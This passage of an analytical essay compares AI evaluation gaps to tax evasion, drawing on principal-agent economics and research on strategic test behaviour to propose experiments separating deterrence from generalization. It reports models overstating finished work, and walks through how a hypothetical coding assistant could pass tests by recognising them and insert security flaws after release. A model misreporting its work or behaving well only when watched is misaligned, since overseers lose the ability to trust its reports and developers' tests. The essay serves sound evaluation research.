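Suppose that more Danes become freelancers until each kind of income makes up half of the total. If the two rates stay the same, the average rises to (0.23% + 17.1%)/2, or about 8.7%. Total evasion is then more than five times as high, even though people report salaries and fees just as they did before. In reality the rates might also change, since someone who lives on fees has more to gain from hiding them than someone who gives two lectures a year.

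The same thing could happen when people move from mainly chatting with a model to giving it long tasks as an agent. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the situations that its training and testing cover and in 5% of the others. If 2% of chats fall outside that coverage, the model misbehaves in about 0.2% of chats. If 40% of agent tasks fall outside it, the same model misbehaves in about 2.1% of those tasks, roughly ten times as often.

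Long tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an unauthorized action, a five-step task includes at least one about 0.5% of the time, and a 200-step task about 18% of the time. The same model could therefore look much safer if its developer reports failures per step rather than per task.

These numbers are invented, and developers rarely know the real ones. A test can measure the failure rate in the situations it covers, but developers have to look at actual use to find out how much of it falls outside those situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that much current testing covers the wrong kind of system. Testers commonly ask a model to describe its values or say what it would do in a hypothetical situation, but safety depends on how an agent acts. CSIS's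 *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, adds that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks or repeated interactions.

One researcher's experience fits this account. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes work with two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished, mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results a program could not easily check. The researcher had expected better behaviour after reading Anthropic's system cards, and attributes part of the difference to using the models in unusual ways. Someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming would probably see much less of this.

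These are impressions, not measured rates, and the researcher could not always tell dishonesty from lack of ability. The researcher mainly blames poor scoring of hard-to-check tasks during training, which differs from the cause in the calculation. If that is right, training covered these tasks but gave the wrong signal, so more training with the same kind of score would not help.

### Two results about incomplete measures

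Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) asks why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and anyone can check the completion date. It suggests that homeowners also want things nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, and that a bonus for speed would draw builders' effort away from those things.

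Suppose a builder will work eight hours a day for a flat fee and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between careful work and keeping to schedule. The value of the job is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. For a flat fee, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each, which gives a value of 16. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for keeping to schedule, the builder spends all eight hours on that and the value falls to zero, so the best contract pays no bonus.

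This proof assumes that the unmeasured work is essential, that effort moves freely between the two kinds of work, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The second assumption is the most doubtful for a language model. A builder who spends an hour on speed has one hour less for care, but learning to be honest in one kind of task doesn't leave a model less able to be honest in another.

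Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover tasks that help each other. Ignoring risk, and provided that the agent does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the agent does more of it. C₁₂ is positive if work on one task makes the other more costly, and negative if it makes the other less costly. With B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal to 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5.

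Generalization resembles the case where C₁₂ is negative. If rewarding honesty on scored tasks also makes a model more honest on unscored ones, the theory implies that developers should reward it more strongly. If rewarding a finished-looking result makes honest reporting less likely, they should reward that result less. Only experiments can show which case applies to a given model.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine that pursues a score covering only some of what people care about. One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score includes only the first two. The total value is the sum of all four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100.

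Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the system starts with a good deal of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the total value rises and then falls below where it began. Anyone who looked only at the score, or stopped watching partway, would think the system had succeeded.

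Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, everything the score omits ends up at its minimum. If any omitted thing were above its minimum, the machine could give up a little more of it and use the freed resources to raise its score. They also found conditions under which the total value must eventually fall below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing any one thing to an extreme eventually becomes impossible or not worth the resources it takes, and that something the score omits can become very bad.

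The proof assumes that everything competes for limited resources, that the machine maximizes its score, and that nobody changes how the score is calculated along the way. Developers stop training long before the score reaches its maximum, and they do revise how they calculate it. A language model also starts with habits learned from human writing, some of them good, so what the score leaves out may still affect its behavior.

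In the model, outcomes are better when people can change the score at regular intervals. They can include whatever matters most at the time and revise the score before the things it leaves out deteriorate too far. This works if the machine changes things slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Developers do something similar when they turn failures in use into new tests, as does a tax authority when it extends reporting after finding evasion.

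Both results are about aspects of a task that a measure omits. An untested situation is a different kind of gap, because the developer may have a good measure but never have applied it there. Neither proof establishes how a model will behave in that situation. The results therefore give more reason to worry about long tasks that developers score inaccurately than about tasks that are merely unfamiliar.

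### Objections to the comparison

#### Training changes the model itself

A tax authority makes evasion riskier but doesn't change what the taxpayer wants. If Danish employers stopped reporting wages, people who had declared their salaries only because of the reports could start hiding them the next year. Training, by contrast, changes a model's parameters, and the changes remain after training ends. A model that has learned to leave a user's files alone may therefore continue to do so when nobody is scoring it.

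This is a serious difference, but a process that changes the thing itself can still produce behaviour that is good only in tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on digital organisms, simple programs that copy themselves and evolve. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured the organisms' replication rate in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. The test had selected for a low rate only while it was running, so the organisms could evolve this pattern without any fear of being caught.

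#### A model may have nothing to gain

Any taxpayer who hides income keeps more money, whatever their character, but a model may have no lasting interest in misbehaving. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, Ω would then be zero, and the model would have no reason to change its behaviour if the checks stopped. They assume that Ω can be positive because common training methods reward plausible answers over admissions of uncertainty.

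Training can therefore supply a motive, or something that works like one, but perhaps only in some situations. The Redwood Research author suspects that the overselling comes from a mix of habits that were rewarded in training, and sees no sign of a coherent hidden goal. Such habits should appear in tasks similar to those where they were rewarded, whereas a taxpayer's interest in money applies to any income they can hide.

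#### A model may not know what developers check

Danish taxpayers can see which figures the tax authority already has, because they are printed on the assessment notice, but a model gets no list of the situations its developers check. If it cannot distinguish those situations from others, it cannot misbehave only in the unchecked ones.

People usually reply that more capable models will get better at telling tests from real use. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which a company runs 1,000 tests on a programming assistant, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it for 10,000 tasks. The assistant behaves as if its only aim were to insert security flaws after release. They stress that this requires no consciousness or real desire.

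If the assistant can always recognize a test, it passes all 1,000 and then does as it likes, so its test results don't help predict how it will behave in use. If the tests are so realistic that it can never recognize one, it has to misbehave at the same rate in tests and in use, and its best choice is about one task in 1,000. At that rate, the tests have a 63% chance of catching it, and if it passes them all and is released, it inserts about ten flaws instead of 10,000.

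A model that can only sometimes tell tests from real use can still defeat this kind of testing. If real use often contains something no test could include, the model may do best to insert flaws only when it sees that and behave well otherwise. It will then pass any number of tests. If the signs it recognizes appear mostly in tests, their absence suggests real use, so the model may misbehave when it sees none. More tests may then catch it, because some may lack those signs.

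Examining a random sample of real sessions avoids much of this problem, because even a model that knows it is in use can't tell which sessions someone will examine later. The examiner must still recognize misbehaviour, which is often hard. Kovařík and colleagues show that a model with a harmful option that looks innocent would use it instead of behaving well. Random audits of very rich Americans failed to find foreign accounts for much the same reason.

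#### Training can generalize

The comparison's greatest weakness is that training a model in one kind of situation regularly changes what it does in others, while checking a person's salary doesn't obviously make them more honest about lecture fees. If training on wrong advice about cars can bring out a generally toxic character in a model, training on good examples may bring out a generally decent one. A tax authority that checks one kind of income has no comparable way to improve a taxpayer's character.

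However, generalization can be incomplete in ways that tests don't reveal. Some models that appeared to have recovered from bad training misbehaved again when a prompt resembled code. To learn how far good behaviour has spread, a developer has to test unfamiliar situations, and the most worrying are those nobody thinks to try. The blog post *When can we trust model evaluations?* goes further, arguing that behavioural tests are probably adequate for measuring what a model can do, but that judging its alignment will probably also require understanding how it works inside.

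### Predictions that separate the explanations

Three explanations of good behaviour in tests make different predictions about behaviour elsewhere. If deterrence is responsible, a model behaves well where it expects someone to check, and misbehaviour should rise sharply where it believes developers aren't observing. If generalization is incomplete, behaviour should get worse as situations become less like those in training, whatever the model believes about being observed. If training has produced a broadly good character, neither the model's beliefs about being observed nor the situation's similarity to training should matter much.

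A suitable experiment would vary both how familiar the task is and how likely the model thinks it is that someone is watching. The table gives invented rates of misbehaviour to show the pattern each explanation predicts.

| Situation | Deterrence | Incomplete generalization | Broad good character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, model expects a check | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Familiar task, model expects no check | 20% | 1% | 1% |
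| Unfamiliar task, model expects a check | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar task, model expects no check | 20% | 20% | 1% |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Ordinary tests mostly cover the first row, where all three explanations predict the same thing. Comparing the first row with the last would not separate deterrence from incomplete generalization either, because both the task and the expectation have changed. The Danish authority's letters were useful for a similar reason, since they changed how likely people thought an audit was without changing their income.

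A sudden jump alone would not establish deterrence, because a prompt that resembles code can also cause one without implying that nobody is watching. Researchers would have to show that the jump moves when the model's expectation of a check changes but the task stays the same. Expectations could also matter in ways that deterrence does not predict. For example, in OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, models ignored warnings more often in the tests.

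Changing a model's expectations about monitoring is also difficult. Telling it that nobody is watching may make it suspect a test, since real users seldom say so. Researchers could instead vary small signs of monitoring that occur in real use and check, as far as possible, whether the model noticed them. Unfamiliar tasks are often harder too, and an honest mistake can look like misconduct. Comparing unfamiliar tasks with harmless ones of similar difficulty would help distinguish mistakes from misconduct.

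Evidence for good character would also have to come from situations where misbehaving has some advantage, such as a higher score or an easier way to finish. A model that behaves well when it has nothing to gain is like a Dane whose only income is a salary, and whose accurate return is little evidence of whether they would report a cash fee.

The explanations also differ on what happens when developers add a new kind of situation to training. Under deterrence, behaviour should improve in that situation and in others where the model now predicts that someone will check. Misbehaviour may move elsewhere, as it did when Ecuadorian firms declared more revenue and then more costs. Under incomplete generalization, behaviour should also improve in untrained situations that resemble the new one, even if the model predicts with confidence that nobody is checking them.
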